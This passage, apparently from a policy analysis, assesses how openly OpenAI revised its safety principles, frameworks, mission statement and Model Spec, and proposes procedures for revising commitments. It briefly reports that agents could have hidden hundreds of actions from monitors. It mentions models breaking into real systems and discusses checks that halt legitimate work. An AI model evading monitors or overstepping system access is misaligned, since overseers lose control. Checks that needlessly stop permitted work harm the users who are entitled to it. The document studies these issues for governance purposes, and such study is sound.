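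On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. Next time, it could ask evaluators like these to verify the fixes before it restarts training, and publish their findings the same day.

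## How OpenAI revises its principles and whether it explains the changes

OpenAI changed how it trained and monitored its models during the August pause, and announced that it would rewrite the policy behind those practices. In April, Altman had promised that the company would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Four questions are enough to test that promise:

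1. Notice: did OpenAI tell the public about the change by the time it took effect?
2. Reasons: did it explain that particular change?
3. Record: did it list what had changed, so that readers could compare the old and new wording?
4. Decision-maker: did it name the person or body that approved the change?

Altman's promise to explain "when, how, and why" covers the first three questions. The fourth goes beyond that promise, but without an answer to it, nobody knows whom to question about a change. In the table, a full answer earns one point and a partial answer earns half a point. For the question about the record, a revision earns half a point if outsiders can compare the published texts themselves.

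| Revision | Notice | Reasons | Record | Decision-maker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 principles, compared with the Charter | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1½ |
| Mission statement in tax filings, up to the 2024 filing | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 3½ |
| Rewrite of the framework, announced in August 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 2½ |
| Model Spec, October 2026 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 2½ |

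Only the last two revisions came after Altman's promise, so the earlier ones are evidence of OpenAI's habits. The promise may not cover even those two, because "our operating principles" could mean only the five in the April text. But those five are so general that OpenAI could reverse much of its safety policy without editing them, and the changes that affect people mostly happen in the more detailed documents.

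The April principles explain their changes poorly. Altman published them with a date and his name, but didn't say that they departed from the Charter or why. Readers can compare the two because the Charter is still online, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page linked to it in November. Altman also didn't mention whether the board had approved his text. A paragraph on what had become of the stop-and-assist clause would have improved the explanation considerably.

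### The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings

American charities must describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, collected OpenAI's wording from its returns for 2016 to 2024 and made a version history showing every edit, which OpenAI could have published itself.

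| Filing for | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Drops the wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will build safe AI itself, where it had wanted to help the world build it |
| 2022 | Adds that its AI "safely" benefits humanity |
| 2024 | Cuts the statement to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity |

The last edit attracted the most attention because it removed "safely". Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that every previous filing had contained the word. But Willison's history shows that OpenAI added it only in 2022, though the earlier versions mentioned "safe" AI. The history also shows five changes, not the six in Gioino's headline.

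OpenAI's Charter had included almost the same sentence as the short version since 2018, so the 2024 filing made the tax return match what OpenAI had been telling the public for six years. The edit is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI suddenly lost interest in safety.

It also removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had described OpenAI's work in every earlier version and stayed through years of investment by Microsoft. Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "rephrased" the mission and that the words had changed to serve the same goal. That explanation doesn't address either deletion.

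Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who noticed the change, wrote that it would be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. The company's agreement with California strengthens his concern, because it requires directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. A mission to benefit all of humanity surely rules out catastrophe, but it gives directors less guidance than one that explicitly mentions safety.

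### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI (2023) called the Preparedness Framework "a living document" when it published the first version on 18 December 2023. Version 2, from 15 April 2025, is the best explained of the five revisions. OpenAI gave general reasons for it, such as the need for safeguards that could handle stronger models and more frequent releases, and added a change log with twelve entries.

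Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also describes how the framework can be changed. As with decisions about safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The same person can therefore approve a launch and change the rule that governs it. OpenAI didn't say who approved version 2.

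OpenAI explains some of the changes candidly in the log. It wrote that it was giving less priority to safety drills because it preferred to attack its own safeguards continuously. It also wrote that it no longer tracked persuasion, the risk of models manipulating people on a large scale, because the framework now covered only "severe harm" and it judged that persuasion didn't fit. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the decision on persuasion in its headline.

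Thirteen months later, persuasion returned as "harmful manipulation," one of four risk categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers to monitor for it after release. Even so, regulation seems to have led the company to restore a public commitment it had dropped from its voluntary policy.

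#### The provision for a rival's release

Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, describes the provision openly, but the change log lists it under "Clarify our focus on marginal risk", which understates a change that lets OpenAI require less.

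The reasoning is that blocking attackers on OpenAI's model achieves little if they can already use a rival's. This is somewhat persuasive with one rival and one determined attacker, but less so when several developers reason the same way. Suppose three developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 40%. Each of the three could lower its rate to 60% and still block more than the fourth. An attacker who tried all four models once, with independent chances of success, would have about a 66% chance of getting help before the cuts and 91% after.

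The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether an increase was "meaningful". The provision also fits oddly with the Charter, because it gives OpenAI grounds to be less strict when a rival is careless, whereas in the Charter OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival.

A commentary on version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it has to be that its safeguards work. This criticism is fair, because OpenAI could satisfy every part of the transparency test and still publish a rule that requires very little.

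#### A rule that changed in practice first

OpenAI had expected to update version 2 of its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it didn't. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra as the first Critical model and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The announcement still linked to the framework's April 2025 version.

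OpenAI gave notice on 18 August, when it wrote that its models required an approach that went beyond the current framework. It described the changes it had already made to monitoring and security but set no date for the new text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023, which understates how much version 2 had changed. On 28 September OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and it doesn't appear to have published one since.

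Acting first and writing the rule later is sensible in an emergency, but it makes OpenAI's compliance with its existing rules harder to judge. Version 2 tells OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Some work on Astra continued in August under security requirements that OpenAI had only just defined. OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule, since it hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was Critical and had described the necessary safeguards by the time it did. On a stricter reading, "halt" means stopping everything until a general standard exists. OpenAI may have had the better reading, but a company can change what a rule requires by reinterpreting it, and that wouldn't appear in a change log.

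Staffing changes can also affect how OpenAI revises its policies, because the head of preparedness is one of the few people OpenAI names as able to propose changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

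According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests, but that same month Anthropic published a 186-page report and said a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards described there. OpenAI slowed down and promised its document later. Critics can examine Anthropic's argument immediately, though someone still has to check whether the company follows those safeguards. OpenAI's slowdown gave more immediate protection but left outsiders with less to check.

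In a post that Axios quotes, Altman presented the slowdown as something "we always said" OpenAI would do when capabilities outpaced safety. The framework's rule on halting supports this, but OpenAI announced the same day that the framework was no longer enough. Readers could have learned more from a list of what the company had kept and what it had found inadequate.

### The Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reasoned that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

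The reorganisation seems to shift the emphasis. In March, OpenAI described a "chain of command" in which models follow the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people might disagree with the result. It didn't want models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society. In the October version, models serve what people value, within firm limits, and instructions are usually the clearest sign of what people value.

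The two approaches will usually lead to the same behaviour. They could differ if a user tells a model to delete an old folder and the model finds that the folder holds the only copy of the user's tax records. A model that focuses on intent has more reason to stop and ask. That would help the user here, but focusing on intent also gives the model more discretion to decide what people really want.

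OpenAI gave notice and reasons for this revision, and it publishes the Model Spec in dated editions that anyone can compare. But comparing the wording doesn't reveal much after a reorganisation, because nearly every passage may have moved or changed. It would be more useful to show how a model should answer twenty difficult requests under the old and new editions. Changes to the Spec matter more now that the Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion, because OpenAI relies partly on the Spec to handle it.

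### Trading empowerment for resilience

Altman's example of adaptability was a future period in which OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". In such a period, users with legitimate purposes would wait longer for a model, have to prove who they are, or find that the model refuses or interrupts their work.

Astra's release in September closely fits this description. OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. It warned everyone else that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some with no direct connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user might have to review an action before the model continued. For customers using the model through their own software, the task would stop. OpenAI admitted that it expected more friction at launch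 "than we ultimately intend".

In exchange, users got better protection from other people. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths.

Judging the trade-off also requires knowing how often the checks stop legitimate work, and OpenAI gave no figure for that in its September announcement. Suppose people give Astra a million tasks a day, of which 100 are attacks. If the checks wrongly interrupt one legitimate task in a thousand, they interrupt about 1,000 legitimate tasks a day to stop at most 100 attacks. That would be worthwhile if one of the attacks would have shut down a hospital, but not if nearly all of them would have failed anyway.

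OpenAI has traded empowerment for resilience, at least in cybersecurity, by withholding a model's strongest abilities from ordinary users. It announced the restrictions, explained them and promised to adjust them, but it never mentioned the April principles or described the decision as such a trade. OpenAI could reply that no principle changed, because Altman also wrote under empowerment that the company would err on the side of caution. That defence is reasonable, but if these restrictions don't count as a trade, it is hard to think of what his example would refer to.

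Declaring that Astra began one of the "periods" Altman wrote about would have had a practical use. Because a period has an end, users could have asked OpenAI what evidence would end this one.

Biology is a less clear case. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to vetted researchers and government partners, so the general public never had access to lose. The company presented the programme as giving defenders extra access, but it could just as accurately have described it as keeping a powerful tool from everyone else.

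OpenAI's policy also allowed this kind of trade before Altman described it as a future possibility. In April 2025, version 2 of the framework listed "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard, which involved checking users' identities and reserving stronger capabilities for trusted users. In February 2026, two months before Altman's text, OpenAI released the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity.

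Restricted access empowers some people more than others. An approved security team gets more from Astra than it had before, while an independent researcher may get less. If OpenAI decides who qualifies, restricted access also conflicts with Altman's first principle, democratization, because it gives the company more say over who can use a powerful technology. Publishing the approval criteria and rejection rate would ease that conflict.

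### Promises that restrain and promises that can change

OpenAI's promise to change its positions makes each of its other promises less reliable. A promise restrains a company only if the company loses something by breaking or revising it. Suppose stopping a training run would cost a company $500 million, and abandoning a promise to stop would cost it $50 million in lost trust and departing staff. A company that considered only money would abandon the promise. If abandoning the promise cost $1 billion, the company would stop the run, even if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

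The second outcome is a problem because AI companies write their rules before they understand what they are dealing with. In version 2, OpenAI stopped judging safeguards by repeating capability tests on the protected model, because it had come to think the method was flawed. A literal halt on all Astra development would have stopped work on making Astra safer, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first. Its old monitoring rules missed the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated the model.

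Ideally, a promise would be hard to revise for money but easy to revise in response to new knowledge. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason led to a change, since a company that discovers its rule is too strict usually also profits from relaxing it. Three kinds of procedure might help. The table applies each to changes that OpenAI has made or allowed for, with the notice and approval rules covering only changes that loosen a safeguard.

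| Change | Revision only towards caution | 30 days' advance notice | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring more monitoring, August 2026 | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |
| Giving less priority to safety drills, 2025 | Forbidden | After 30 days | If the approver agrees that other tests are better |
| Ceasing to track persuasion, 2025 | Forbidden | After 30 days | If the approver thinks other policies cover it |
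| Lowering safeguards after a rival's release | Forbidden | After 30 days | If the approver confirms the effect on risk |

Allowing OpenAI to revise its policy only towards caution would be the simplest rule and the hardest to abuse. But it would preserve useless rules along with good ones, and it contradicts Altman's plan to relax constraints as evidence accumulates. The cautious direction is also not always obvious. For example, keeping Astra from a hospital's security team makes misuse less likely but leaves the hospital's software unrepaired for longer.

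Advance notice is more flexible. It gives employees, customers and legislators a chance to object before a change takes effect, though it restrains OpenAI only if some of them do. The company's best existing rule comes close to requiring such notice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires OpenAI to present material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and publish the changes, with its justification, within 30 days after the update. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and launched it on 3 September. If it had loosened the framework on 7 August, it could have waited until 6 September to publish the change, three days after the launch.

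The rule also doesn't cover the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Extending the rule to the framework would put very little burden on the company.

Outside approval would be the strongest restraint, because OpenAI would have to persuade somebody who doesn't profit from the change. The approver would need to be independent enough to refuse a change, have the technical knowledge to recognise a bad rule, and have enough time to do both between model releases. The Safety and Security Committee is the obvious candidate. It can already review decisions under the Preparedness Framework, but only the full board can reverse them, so OpenAI would have to give the committee the right to refuse a change. Some of its members are also directors of the business, so an approver with no ties to OpenAI would be more convincing.

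The most workable rule would probably let OpenAI tighten a safeguard immediately but require notice and approval before it loosens one. Large revisions would be harder to handle because they tend to do both. Version 2, for example, stopped tracking persuasion but gave much more attention to models that might act against OpenAI from the inside. OpenAI could split such a revision, putting the stricter parts into effect at once and holding back the rest until the committee approved it.
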